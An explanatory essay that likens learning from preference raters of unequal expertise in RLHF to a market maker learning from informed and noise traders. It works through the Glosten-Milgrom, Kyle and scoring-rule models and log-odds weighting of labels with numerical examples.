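# Adverse selection and learning from raters of unequal expertise

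## What do buying judgements and making a market have in common?

Preference learning trains an AI model on judgements of which of two outputs is better. Raters, who may be people or AI models, make these judgements. The label buyer is the organisation that pays for the judgements and trains a model on them. Raters differ in what they know about medicine, law, programming and other subjects a chatbot may be asked about, and the label buyer often cannot tell who knows what. Since the 1970s, economists have studied a similar problem faced by market makers, dealers who post prices at which they will buy from or sell to anyone. Some of the people they trade with know more about the asset than they do and don't disclose this.

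A market maker and a label buyer both have to draw conclusions from the actions of people whose knowledge they cannot see. But the market maker loses money to people who know more and earns it back from people who do not, while the label buyer pays to learn from people who know more.

### From a rater's choice to a trained model

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe it in stages. Developers start with a language model that has already learned to predict text and to imitate good answers. Then:

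1. The model produces two answers to the same prompt.
2. A rater reads both and picks the better one. This choice is the label.
3. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to score answers so that the ones raters chose tend to score higher.
4. They train the language model further to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. Without the penalty, the model may exploit errors in the reward model instead of improving.

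Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons are popular because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. The chosen answer only has to be better than the other one, so it may still be wrong.

The step from labels to scores usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ is

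P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = e^r(x, y₁) / (e^r(x, y₁) + e^r(x, y₂)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

Liu, Shi and Sun take an example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback on many language models. The question is who the president of South Africa is. One answer was "Jacob Zuma". The rater preferred the other, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. Suppose a reward model scores the Zuma answer 0.5 and the Ramaphosa answer 2. The difference is 1.5, so the formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^−1.5), or about 82%, that a rater picks the Ramaphosa answer. Adding ten points to both scores would not change this probability, because it depends only on the difference. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

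The formula has no term for who the rater is. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds one with a simple model in which the rater either judges each pair carefully, choosing with the true preference probability, or flips a coin. If 40% of the labels in the example were coin flips, the Ramaphosa answer would win 69% of the time instead of 82%. The fitted score gap would shrink from 1.5 to about 0.8, but the order of the answers would stay the same.

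Errors that raters share do more damage. Suppose physicians pick the sounder of two medical answers 90% of the time, and laypeople, drawn to the more fluent one, only 40%. A pool with one physician for every nine laypeople then picks the sounder answer 45% of the time, and the reward model learns to score the worse answer higher. More labels from the same pool would reduce the uncertainty in this ranking without correcting it.

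### What the label buyer cannot see

Someone on HealthTap, a website where doctors answer medical questions, asked, "Will getting lung reduction surgery fix my subcutaneous emphysema?" A doctor replied that it would not. The condition, in which air collects under the skin, usually results from a collapsed lung, and the treatment is a tube that drains the air. GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, replied that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. A layperson may well find that answer sensible and modest, but a physician would notice that it leaves out the cause and the treatment.

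The exchange comes from Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, who collected 150 such questions and had four physicians grade GPT-3's answers for accuracy. In one experiment, 96 laypeople judged a selection of answers without knowing the source. They called 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors' own, though the last two figures did not differ significantly. The grades may be somewhat harsh, because in a follow-up physicians marked AI answers down when they knew the source and saw no significant difference when they did not. Even so, a label buyer could infer very little about accuracy from a layperson's approval. GPT-3 is long out of date, but a newer model's rarer mistakes may be no easier for a layperson to catch.

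A physician's choice and a layperson's look the same in the data. The buyer can ask for credentials, but *An Active Learning Approach for Jointly Estimating Worker Performance and Annotation Reliability* (2014) listed overstated qualifications among the causes of poor crowdsourced labels, along with low motivation, haste and vandalism. Buyers also tend to deal with a vendor rather than the raters. Lambert describes a typical small contract, worth about $500,000 over six weeks, in which the buyer expects to throw out a good part of the early batches. Quality control relies on an honour code or cumbersome expert checks, according to *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), and the engineers who receive the labels usually treat them as correct.

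A buyer could not rely on credentials alone, even if they were honest. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a 2025 study of advice about medicines, evaluators at beginner, advanced and expert level compared the same 70 pairs of answers, one by a physician and one by a chatbot. The advanced evaluator found factual errors in 32.9% of the chatbot's answers, fewer than the beginner (45.7%) or the expert (55.7%). Yet each preferred the physician's answer in at least 97% of pairs. A buyer who recorded only preferences would have seen near-perfect agreement and missed these differences. The study is too small to show how training affects error-finding in general, but it does show that raters can agree on the better answer while disagreeing widely about the facts.

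Hiring a physician helps with the lung question, but it stops helping once a model's answers go beyond what any available physician can check. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI on tasks that the supervisors cannot judge reliably without help.

### The market maker's position

A market maker posts one price at which it will buy and a higher one at which it will sell. The gap between them is the bid-ask spread. An informed trader knows more about the asset's value than the market maker does. A noise trader places orders that carry no information about that value, perhaps because of a mistaken hunch or a need for cash. *The Only Game in Town Trader Description* (Brigida, 2022), a teaching note on a 1971 article by Bagehot, lists traders with a mistaken hunch and traders who need cash as separate types. The market maker generally gains from both types and loses to informed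 traders.

Suppose a dealer believes a share is worth 100, and buys at 99 and sells at 101. A trader who knows that tomorrow's news will lift the share to 110 buys at 101, and the dealer loses 9. Noise traders buy and sell equally often, so the dealer earns 1 from each on average and needs nine of them to cover the loss to one informed trader. If informed traders become more common, the dealer has to widen the spread.

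This is a case of adverse selection, a loss caused when one side of a deal knows something relevant that the other cannot see beforehand. Glosten and Milgrom proved in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (1985) that adverse selection produces a spread even when the dealer has no costs and makes no profit on average. The dealer in their model begins to resemble a label buyer because it also learns from each order and revises its prices.

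| Dealer market | Preference learning |
|---|---|
| The asset's true value | The answer's true quality |
| An order to buy or sell | A label in favour of one answer |
| The market maker's price | The current estimate of quality |
| Informed share: the fraction of orders that come from knowledge | Rater expertise: the fraction of a rater's labels that come from knowledge |
| Settlement: a later event reveals the value | Often no such event |

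The share of informed traders in a market and the expertise of a rater enter the same formula. In the version of the model in *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (Roşu, 2022), when the asset is worth more than the asking price, an informed trader always buys and an uninformed one buys half the time. If a share ν of traders is informed, a buy order then arrives with probability ν + (1 − ν)/2, or (1 + ν)/2. Liu, Wang and colleagues model a rater who either judges carefully or flips a coin. If the rater judges carefully with probability ν, and careful judgements are always right, the rater's accuracy q (the probability of a correct label) is also (1 + ν)/2. A rater who knows the answer for 60% of pairs and guesses on the rest is therefore right 80% of the time. Neither source draws this parallel, which follows from comparing the two formulas.

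Glosten and Milgrom also allow for informed traders who have no private information but are skilled at processing public information. This describes the physician well, who reads the same two answers as the layperson but learns more from them.

The two situations also differ in information and incentives. Traders in the model are anonymous, whereas a label buyer can usually link labels to an account and study that account's record. But the label buyer often knows less about which answer was better, because there is no equivalent of an earnings announcement to reveal it. An informed trader profits from acting on knowledge without the market maker having to arrange it, while a rater on a flat fee earns the same for a correct label as for a guess. In this respect the label buyer is more like the customers in George Akerlof's market for lemons, who cannot tell good used cars from bad ones before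 they pay.

### Knowledge, effort and values

Suppose three raters compare the doctor's reply about lung surgery with GPT-3's and all choose GPT-3's, so the buyer receives three identical labels. The first rater is a layperson who read both replies carefully and found GPT-3's more reasonable. The second is a physician at the end of a long session who skipped the doctor's reply. The third is a physician who knows that the doctor's reply is more accurate but thinks patients will understand GPT-3's better. Participants in Shekar and colleagues' experiment did find the AI answers easier to understand.

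The layperson lacks knowledge, and a buyer who cannot see this beforehand faces adverse selection. The tired physician lacks effort, and economists call the resulting problem moral hazard, a loss that arises because one side cannot observe how hard the other tries. The physician who favours the clearer answer has different values and has not made a mistake, so the buyer loses only if they have already decided that accuracy matters more than clarity. A bonus for diligence might get the tired physician to try harder, but it would not help the layperson. A filter that removes raters who disagree with experts might exclude both, but it would also discard the opinion about clarity.

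Early work on crowdsourcing treated effort as the main problem. In *The Labor Economics of Paid Crowdsourcing*, Horton and Chilton (2010) argued that getting workers to show up and try was a bigger problem than their private information. Rejecting bad work is enough when the buyer can see the quality of the output and that quality depends mostly on effort. This is true of typing out a receipt but not of the lung question, because a buyer who could see which label was right would hardly need the rater.

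Liu, Wang and colleagues name both exhaustion and lack of expertise as causes of poor labels, but they analyse a contract about effort, in which the company offers payment terms and the rater decides how carefully to work. Their coin-flip formula fits ignorance as well as carelessness, so a run of labels at chance level cannot by itself show whether the rater was ignorant or careless. *Users as Annotators* (2025) tries to isolate attention by studying people who compare answers to their own questions, and so tend to know the subject. One answer comes from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one. Attentive users should favour the stronger model's answer more often, while casual users should choose each about equally often. But attentive users who cannot tell the answers apart will also choose each about equally often.

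Value differences raise the prior question of what a rater is for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles:

- **Extension.** Raters apply the designers' own views to new cases, so designers should choose people who judge as they would. Coyne places OpenAI's InstructGPT here, since its designers leaned against applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.
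- **Evidence.** Raters inform the designers about something, which may be a fact or the beliefs of a community. For difficult facts, expertise should decide who rates.
- **Authority.** Raters settle how a system should behave because they represent the public, so the pool should be random or representative.

The comparison with a market maker works when raters' judgements are treated as evidence about facts. An asset has one value at settlement, so a trader who bet the other way was wrong. When raters instead have authority over the answer, a dissenter is not wrong in that sense, and giving experts extra weight would take votes away from everyone else. Coyne recommends splitting the rating task into dimensions and giving raters the role that suits each one. For the lung question, physicians could rate accuracy and a broad sample of patients could rate clarity.

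Such differences persist among experts. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) studies expert disagreement on subjective questions rather than treating it as noise. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports both difficulties in one body of preference data, where some pairs were hard to judge without domain expertise and some preferences had no universal answer. When its developers mixed pairs with opposite preferences, their reward models tended to rely on superficial features such as text format. Some raters may also misreport on purpose. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists strategic and ideologically motivated raters among the hazards, and these raters have both different values and a reason to hide them.

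### What published work already connects

*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) makes the most direct link in print. It treats "information asymmetry" in economics and "scalable oversight" in AI alignment as two names for one problem, cites Akerlof's lemons, and generalises a proposal by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger to supervise AI through market making. It deals with an AI system or seller that knows more than its evaluator, not with a pool of raters who know different amounts.

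Other work connects buying judgements and market making only partially. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Market Is the Reward*, describe market making as an online learning problem and argue for designing whole markets with machine learning, but their subject is AI agents that trade. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) points to theoretical work on the mathematical connections between machine-learning algorithms and artificial prediction markets, in which software agents trade on the probability of an event. Liu, Wang and colleagues apply contract theory to raters, but to their effort rather than their expertise.

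No published paper appears to apply the Glosten-Milgrom model to preference raters. The table of correspondences therefore rests on a comparison of formulas from separate literatures. Only data on raters, not evidence from stock markets, can show whether real raters behave as the formulas imply.

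## How does a market maker learn from traders whose knowledge it cannot see?

A market maker cannot tell which of its customers are informed, but it can work out how much an order from an unknown customer reveals. *Information thermodynamics of financial markets* (Touzo, Marsili and Zagier, 2020) sets out a version of Glosten and Milgrom's model simple enough to calculate by hand.

### Learning one order at a time

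The asset will turn out to be worth either 1 or 0, and the market maker initially believes it is worth 1 with probability p. Traders arrive one by one, and each buys or sells one unit. A fraction ν of them know the value and trade on it. The rest are noise traders, who buy or sell with equal probability. The market maker knows ν, though in practice it would have to estimate ν from the orders.

Take ν = 0.2 and p = 0.5. If the asset is worth 1, all the informed traders and half the noise traders buy, so the next order is a buy with probability 0.2 + 0.8/2 = 0.6. If the asset is worth 0, only noise traders buy, and the probability is 0.4. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the asset is worth 1, given that the next trader buys, is

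(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6

The market maker therefore asks 0.6, and by the same reasoning it bids 0.4. At an asking price of 0.6, it loses 0.4 on the 60% of sales where the asset is worth 1 and gains 0.6 on the other 40%, so it breaks even. It can't ask for more because a competitor would undercut it, and it would lose money on average if it asked for less.

After a buy, the market maker raises its estimate to 0.6 and repeats the calculation from there. The arithmetic is easier in odds, the probability of 1 divided by the probability of 0. Each buy multiplies the odds by (1 + ν)/(1 − ν), which is 1.5 here, and each sale divides them by the same factor.

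| Buys so far | Odds | Estimated value | Next bid | Next ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 3.375 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.84 |

Only the surplus of buys over sales matters, not the order of the trades. The logarithm of the factor, ln((1 + ν)/(1 − ν)), is also the log-odds weight of a label from a rater whose accuracy is (1 + ν)/2.

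### Who pays for the spread

The bid of 0.4 is lower than the ask of 0.6 because a buy is good news about the asset, a sale is bad news, and the market maker has to set both prices before it knows whether the next trader will buy or sell.

*Generalized second law of thermodynamics in the Glosten-Milgrom model* (Carmier, 2022) gives a formula for the spread. When the market maker is most uncertain, with an estimate of 0.5, the spread equals ν, the share of traders who are informed. If half the traders are informed, the market maker buys at 0.25 and sells at 0.75. If none are, it buys and sells at 0.5, because orders carry no information about the value. The spread also narrows as the market maker becomes surer of the value, falling in the table from 0.20 to about 0.14 after three buys.

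Noise traders pay for all of the informed traders' gains. Noise traders make up 80% of traders and lose half the spread on average, or 0.1 on the first order. Informed traders make up 20% and gain 0.4 each. Weighted by these shares, the loss and the gain are both 0.08, so the market maker passes the money from one group to the other.

Each order from the informed traders moves the price closer to the truth, which limits how much they can gain. Touzo and colleagues proved an upper limit on their total expected gain that holds however many orders follow, and in the example it is about 2.85. Carmier proved that at every stage, the informed traders' gain so far is at most a fixed multiple of the information that the orders have revealed, so they cannot profit without revealing some of what they know.

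### When prices find the truth, and when they do not

If the asset is worth 1, about 60 of the first 100 orders will be buys. That surplus of 20 buys multiplies the odds by 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, and raises the estimate above 0.999. Early prices can still mislead. Even when the asset is worth 1, there is a 6.4% chance that the first three orders are all sales, which would lower the estimate to 0.23. But the informed traders keep buying, and in the long run their orders outweigh any chance surplus of sales.

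A market maker learns much more slowly when a smaller share of traders is informed. In Carmier's simulations, the learning time seems to grow as 1/ν², where ν is the informed share, so a market with 2% informed traders needs about a hundred times as many orders as one with 20%.

This convergence depends on the noise traders' mistakes cancelling out. Suppose the asset is worth 0, but 70% of the noise traders buy because they read the same enthusiastic article. Buys then make up 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%, of orders. A market maker that still assumes noise traders buy or sell on a coin flip will become almost certain that the asset is worth 1. The reward model went wrong in a similar way when most of its raters were laypeople who preferred the more fluent medical answer.

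### Why an informed trader holds back

The informed traders in this model trade one unit whenever their turn comes, without considering what their orders reveal. Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, studied a single informed trader who takes this into account. The trader knows the asset's final value v and chooses how much to buy or sell, while noise traders place a random total order u at the same time. The market makers see only the sum of the two orders and set one price for everyone, equal to the expected value of v given that sum.

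Suppose that v has a normal distribution with mean p₀ and standard deviation σv, and that u has a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σu. Kyle proved that there is exactly one equilibrium in which both sides follow linear rules:

- The informed trader orders x = (σu/σv)(v − p₀).
- The market makers set the price at p₀ + λ(x + u), where λ = σv/(2σu).

λ is the price impact, the amount by which one extra unit of orders moves the price. The informed trader expects a profit of (v − p₀ − λx)x, which is largest when x = (v − p₀)/(2λ). The market makers choose the λ that gives the best prediction of v from total orders, given how the informed trader behaves. The two rules above are the only linear pair that satisfies both requirements.

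Suppose a share has an expected value of $100 with a standard deviation of $10, and noise orders have a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. Each share bought then raises the price by half a cent. A trader who knows the share is worth $110 could buy 2,000 shares, but this would push the expected price to $110 and leave no profit. Buying 1,000 gives an expected price of $105 and a profit of $5,000. Buying 500 or 1,500 would earn only $3,750.

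The informed trader therefore stops when the price has moved, on average, halfway to the true value. The market makers' uncertainty also falls by half, since the variance of v given the price is σv²/2. Kyle describes noise trading as camouflage for the informed trader. If noise orders double, the informed trader doubles the order and earns twice as much, and the price reveals exactly as much as before.

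With many rounds of trading, the informed trader also has to avoid moving later prices against themselves, and so reveals the information gradually. By the end, the price reflects all of it. Glosten and Milgrom's market maker handles orders one at a time while Kyle's batches them, but the two models can lead to similar behaviour. Li and Xing (2013), in *Asymptotic Glosten Milgrom Equilibrium*, added a strategic informed trader to Glosten and Milgrom's model and showed that the trader's behaviour approaches Kyle's solution as orders get smaller.

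A rater on a flat fee has no such reason to hold back, because a correct label does not lower the fee for the next one.

### Why a market needs someone to lose

Both models assume that noise traders will keep trading even though they lose money. Without them, there might be no trade. In the two-value model, if everyone is informed, the market maker asks 1 and bids 0, and nobody can gain by trading.

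Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved a much more general result, the no-trade theorem. Suppose risk-averse traders share the same initial beliefs and have already divided their assets so that no further exchange would benefit everyone. Some of them then receive private information. If all are rational and know that the others are, they will still never agree to trade.

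Suppose two investors both value an asset at 0.5, and one offers to buy it from the other for 0.55. The buyer had no reason to want the asset yesterday, so the offer must come from good news, and the asset is probably worth more than 0.55. The owner therefore refuses, and has even more reason to refuse a higher offer. *Learning and Belief Based Trade* gives the core of a simple proof, which is that a trade both sides accept would leave neither worse off in expectation, contradicting the assumption that the starting allocation could not be improved.

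Milgrom and Stokey themselves asked how information gets into prices if, as their theorem implies, informed traders do not trade. They answered that explaining this requires a model of how prices form. Uneasy Money's *More on Arrow’s Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) objects that their assumptions remove the need for any such model, because every trader can already calculate the equilibrium price. People clearly do trade on information, so at least one assumption must fail in practice. Glosten and Milgrom's model drops the assumption that everyone trades on beliefs about value. Some people trade for other reasons, such as selling shares to pay for a house, and are willing to lose half the spread to do so.

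Prediction markets, in which people trade on whether an event will happen, attract few customers of this kind. Their organisers often subsidise trading instead, by running an automated market maker that they expect to lose money. They pay because they want the forecast, much as a label buyer pays for judgements.

### A market maker with a fixed budget

The standard way to subsidise a prediction market is Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule. Brahma, Das and Magdon-Ismail (2010), in *Comparing Prediction Market Structures, With an Application to Market Making*, describe how it works for a share that pays 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. If traders have so far bought a net total of s shares, the current price is

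e^(s/b) / (1 + e^(s/b))

and a trader who wants Q more shares pays

b ln(1 + e^((s+Q)/b)) − b ln(1 + e^(s/b))

The organiser chooses b before trading begins. With b = 100, the first 50 shares cost about 28.1 and raise the price from 0.5 to 0.62. A larger b makes the price move less for each share, which suits traders but raises the organiser's possible loss. That loss cannot exceed b ln 2, or about 69 when b = 100, however well informed the traders are.

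The scoring rule does not depend on who is trading or how much they are likely to know, but it can produce the same price after each trade as a Glosten-Milgrom market maker. In the two-value model with ν = 0.2, each buy adds ln 1.5 to the log-odds of the Glosten-Milgrom price. Under the scoring rule, each share bought adds 1/b. If b is about 2.47 and every order is for one share, the two prices match after every trade. Buyers still pay different amounts. The first share costs 0.60 from the Glosten-Milgrom market maker but about 0.55 under the scoring rule, because the price rises during the purchase and the buyer pays the average. The difference of about 0.05 is the subsidy. This comparison follows from the two sets of formulas and does not come from Brahma and colleagues.

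In practice b is hard to choose, because it controls the loss limit, the price impact and the speed of adjustment. Prices under the rule also never settle if traders keep disagreeing, because the thousandth trade moves the price about as much as the tenth.

### A market maker that learns, and one that learns too well

Sanmay Das had earlier turned Glosten and Milgrom's model into working algorithms, some with Magdon-Ismail. The market maker starts with an estimate of the asset's value and a measure of its uncertainty. It assumes that each trader has a noisy private estimate and buys if that estimate is above the asking price. At a higher price, a trader must be more optimistic to buy, so a purchase reveals more. The algorithm looks for the asking price that equals the asset's expected value given that a trader is willing to buy at that price.

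After every trade the market maker revises its estimate and becomes more certain. In a stable market it converges quickly and its spread becomes very small. But it also becomes overconfident. Its revisions shrink as its uncertainty falls, so if the true value jumps after it has converged, it attributes a long run of one-sided orders mostly to chance. Brahma and colleagues report that the time it needs to recover grows exponentially with the time before the jump.

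Their Bayesian market maker corrects this. It compares how probable a fixed number of recent trades were under its current uncertainty and under twice that uncertainty. If they were more probable under the larger figure, it doubles its uncertainty, which widens the spread and lets the estimate move faster. This occasionally produces a false alarm, when a chance run of buys triggers the doubling even though the estimate was correct.

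The new market maker also learns from trades that do not happen. Traders see a single price, say how many shares they want to buy or sell, and then receive an exact quote, which they can accept or refuse. A trader who asks to buy but refuses the quote probably thinks the value is between the first price and the quote.

In 1,000 simulated markets where the value occasionally jumped by a moderate amount, the Bayesian market maker earned 2,081 on average, while the scoring rule lost 2,457. The spreads were similar, and the Bayesian prices were closer to the true value. When a jump could take the value anywhere between 0 and 100, the Bayesian market maker still earned 603 on average, but its worst loss was about 50,000. The scoring rule's worst loss was about 8,400, within its limit of roughly 8,660, so an organiser with a fixed budget might prefer it.

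Brahma and colleagues then tested the Bayesian market maker and the scoring rule with human traders. Each group traded in two equivalent markets at once, one run by each mechanism, and the researchers swapped which mechanism ran which market between experiments. Comparing separate groups would have been unreliable because a few unusual people can change the result, and a single group trading in two sessions would have learned from the first before starting the second. Participants watched a dot move randomly across a grid. One market concerned how often the dot reached the right edge before the left, and the other how often it reached the bottom before the top. Shares could be worth anything from 0 to 100. In most of the experiments each participant watched a different dot, so each had partial information that became more accurate over time.

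| Experiment | Traders | Profit, Bayesian | Profit, scoring rule | Later error, Bayesian | Later error, scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stable value | 11 | 47,232 | −1,350 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| 2. Value jumps, all see the same dot | 9 | 8,973 | −1,511 | 6.8 | 16.5 |
| 3. Traders see the dot for only two minutes | 17 | 4,084 | −1,602 | 0.9 | 14.6 |
| 4. Stable value, jump possible | 17 | −10,589 | −2,619 | 17.1 | 14.8 |
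| 5. Stable value, jump possible | 17 | 9,135 | −3,169 | 1.0 | 8.2 |
| 6. Value jumps | 17 | 20,226 | −92 | 6.6 | 6.9 |

The errors are the typical distances, in points, between the market maker's estimate and the true value after the market had time to settle. The Bayesian market maker made more money and ended closer to the true value in five of the six experiments.

Several details weaken this result. About 30,000 of the profit in the first experiment came from one participant who was willing to pay 100 for a share worth 73. In the fourth, the true value was about 19, so traders had to sell the shares they had started with to bring the price down from 50. They sold slowly, and the Bayesian market maker took a large loss because it set prices as if their trades reflected the true value. In the sixth, participants misunderstood the payoff and traded near 60 when the final value was 30, which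 makes the reported errors of under 7 points hard to interpret. The groups were also small, and all came from university classes. The experiments show that a market maker can learn from real people and even profit from them, but its prices can also reflect a mistake that most of them share.

A label buyer could make the overconfident market maker's error too. It might conclude from thousands of labels that one style of answer is better, then change its guidelines or move to harder questions. If that style is no longer better, a method that weights old and new labels equally will be slow to show it.

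### When informed traders are good for the market maker

In the models so far, the market maker would rather avoid informed traders. Two recent studies find conditions under which it benefits from them.

In *The Impact of Market Informedness on Market Makers' Profitability*, Ochedzan and Antulov-Fantulin (2026) simulated four kinds of market maker that learned to set prices by trial and error, and varied the share of incoming orders that came from informed traders. In a calm market, the four lost a combined 1.18 on average when that share was 1%, but gained 4.49 at 5% and 14.92 at 90%. The increase was uneven, especially in a volatile market, where the combined result fell from 6.76 at 10% to 2.71 at 70% before rising to 12.82 at 100%.

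Average spreads hardly changed with the informed share, so the market makers did not achieve this by charging more. When few traders were informed, prices drifted away from the true value and then returned suddenly while the market makers had large holdings. More informed traders kept prices close to the true value and made such reversals rarer. In earlier work by Barucci and colleagues (2025), a larger informed share made market makers worse off, but there the market maker set its prices around a reference price from outside the model, which informed traders could not improve by trading.

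The simulation also uses a mild definition of an informed trader. As the price approaches the true value, they become as likely to buy as to sell, so they keep paying the spread even when they have no advantage. Glosten and Milgrom's informed traders never do this, which is why a fully informed market shuts down in their model but is profitable in the simulation. Ochedzan and Antulov-Fantulin did not fit the simulation closely to real market data, so it shows that the benefit is possible but not how common it is.

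The other exception arises in markets where dealers know their customers. In *Information Chasing versus Adverse Selection* (Pinter, Wang and Zou, 2022), dealers compete to trade with an informed customer because they can use what they learn from the trade in later ones. An asset is worth +1 or −1 with equal probability. A speculator pays for a signal about it that is correct with probability (1 + η)/2, the same formula as for a rater's accuracy. The speculator asks several dealers for their buying and selling prices for q units, without saying whether it wants to buy or sell, and trades with the dealer that offers the best terms. Nobody else sees the trade. Noise traders, who want m units in total, then ask all the dealers for prices.

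The dealer who traded with the speculator now knows which way the signal pointed. If the speculator sold, this dealer lowers its prices and leaves other dealers to buy an asset that is probably worth less than they think. The others know that they may win customers precisely when their prices are wrong, so they bid cautiously, and the informed dealer makes an expected profit of mη/2. Competition for the speculator's order passes this profit on in advance. The amount that dealers charge the speculator per unit, relative to the asset's average value, is

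η − mη/(2q)

The first term covers the dealer's expected loss to the speculator, and the second is a discount for the information the dealer gains. Suppose η = 0.6, so the signal is right 80% of the time, and noise traders want 100 units. If the speculator trades 50 units, a dealer expects to lose 30 on that trade and to earn 30 afterwards, so it charges no spread. Pinter and colleagues show that the speculator always chooses the size at which the two amounts cancel. The noise traders pay the 30, just as they bear the cost in Glosten and Milgrom's model.

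In a more general version, the discount can outweigh the charge, so that a better-informed customer gets a better price than a less informed one. This happens when extra knowledge adds less and less to what the dealer can earn later, or when competing dealers are averse to risk. All of this requires that the dealer knows who the customer is and that the trade stays private. On an anonymous exchange, dealers cannot offer informed customers a discount, and if trades are public, every dealer learns the same information from them and has no reason to pay for it.

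Pinter and colleagues studied trades in British government bonds between 2011 and 2017, using records that identify both sides. They classed hedge funds and asset managers as informed if their trading profits were in the top third of that group. These clients paid about 0.5 basis points less per trade than insurers, pension funds and other less sophisticated clients, or about £50 on a trade of £1 million. The gap remained among trades in the same bond, with the same dealer, on the same day. Ranking clients by profit could create part of this gap, since a client who pays less also earns more. But the gap was still about 0.3 to 0.45 basis points when the researchers ranked clients by how well their trades predicted prices over the next 20 days, or by total profit.

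Dealers also did better against less informed clients in months when they gave informed clients better prices, as the theory predicts. Other differences between months could contribute to this correlation.

A dealer of this kind resembles a label buyer more than Glosten and Milgrom's does. It knows whom it is dealing with, pays to learn from people who know more, and recovers the cost by using that knowledge elsewhere. A label buyer does the same when it pays a physician more than a layperson and then trains a model that answers medical questions for many users. But the dealer profits because its rivals don't know what it has learned and noise traders pay more, whereas a better medical model can benefit its users even if every other company has the same labels.

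In the bond data, informed clients got better prices than other clients, but each of them paid more in months when their own trades predicted prices better. Pinter and colleagues' explanation is that a dealer can learn from experience that a hedge fund is usually well informed, but the fund can pretend to know little on a day when it knows a lot. Likewise, a label buyer's records can show which raters know more on average, but not which of a rater's labels were guesses.

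## How much should each rater's judgement count, and whom should one ask?

A label buyer whose records show which raters know more still has to decide how much more their labels should count. If one physician prefers answer B and three laypeople prefer answer A, a simple majority favours A. But *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (Jin, Carman and colleagues, 2018) points out that a majority vote assumes every response is equally good and independent of the others. Dropping the assumption of equal quality leads to a weighted vote, and the market maker's price is an example of such a vote.

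### The price as a weighted vote

Suppose one of two answers is better, and a rater picks it with probability q. A label for B is then q/(1 − q) times as probable if B is better as it is if A is better. By Bayes' rule, the label multiplies the odds on B by this factor. If the buyer had no view beforehand and the raters' errors are independent, the logarithms of the factors simply add up:

ln(odds on B) = Σ ln(qᵢ/(1 − qᵢ)) for raters who chose B − Σ ln(qᵢ/(1 − qᵢ)) for raters who chose A

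Each rater therefore has a vote with weight ln(q/(1 − q)), the log-odds weight.

The market maker does the same sum. In Touzo and colleagues' model, each order multiplies or divides the odds by a fixed factor. If q = (1 + ν)/2, that factor is

(1 + ν)/(1 − ν) = q/(1 − q)

so each order moves the market maker's log-odds by exactly the weight of a label from a rater with accuracy q. The market maker has to use the same ν for every anonymous order, whereas a label buyer can use a different one for each rater.

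| Accuracy q | Informed share ν | Weight of one label | Average movement towards the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.55 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 2.20 | 1.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.60 | 4.50 |

A label from a rater who is right 90% of the time outweighs five unanimous labels from raters who are right 60% of the time, but not six. The last column uses a result from Touzo and colleagues. Wrong labels undo some of the progress that right ones make, so on average each label moves the log-odds towards the truth by ν times its weight. By this measure, a label from the 90% rater is worth about 22 from a 60% rater.

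Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982 that no other rule picks the better answer more often, provided that errors are independent and the buyer knows each rater's accuracy, q. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) notes that the rule is also known as naive Bayes, and *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) gives a short proof. The idea is that any disagreement splits the raters into two camps, one of which must be right. The probability that the first camp is right and the second wrong is the product of q for everyone in the first and 1 − q for everyone in the second. The best rule picks the camp with the larger such product, which is always the camp with the larger total log-odds weight.

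The formula gives a negative weight to a rater who is right less than half the time. The laypeople who picked the sounder medical answer 40% of the time would each have a weight of −0.41, so each of their votes for the fluent answer would count as evidence against it.

### What it is worth to know who said what

Suppose the physician is right 90% of the time and the three laypeople are each right 60% of the time. The physician's label for B multiplies the odds on B by 9. Each layperson's label for A divides them by 1.5, so together the three divide them by 3.375. The resulting odds on B are 2.67 to 1, so B is better with probability 0.73.

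Now suppose the buyer receives the same four labels without names. It knows that one came from the physician but not which. If A is better, there are two ways to get three labels for A and one for B:

- The physician was wrong and all three laypeople were right, with probability 0.1 × 0.6³, or 0.022.
- One layperson was wrong and everyone else was right, with probability 3 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.389.

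These add up to 0.410. If B is better, the total is 0.086, because at least two laypeople must have been wrong. So A is better with probability 0.83. The same four labels support opposite conclusions, depending on whether the buyer knows who gave them.

Unlike this buyer, the classic market maker does not know that exactly one of the four traders is an expert. If it treated each order as coming from someone with the group's average accuracy of 67.5%, it would put the probability of A at 0.81.

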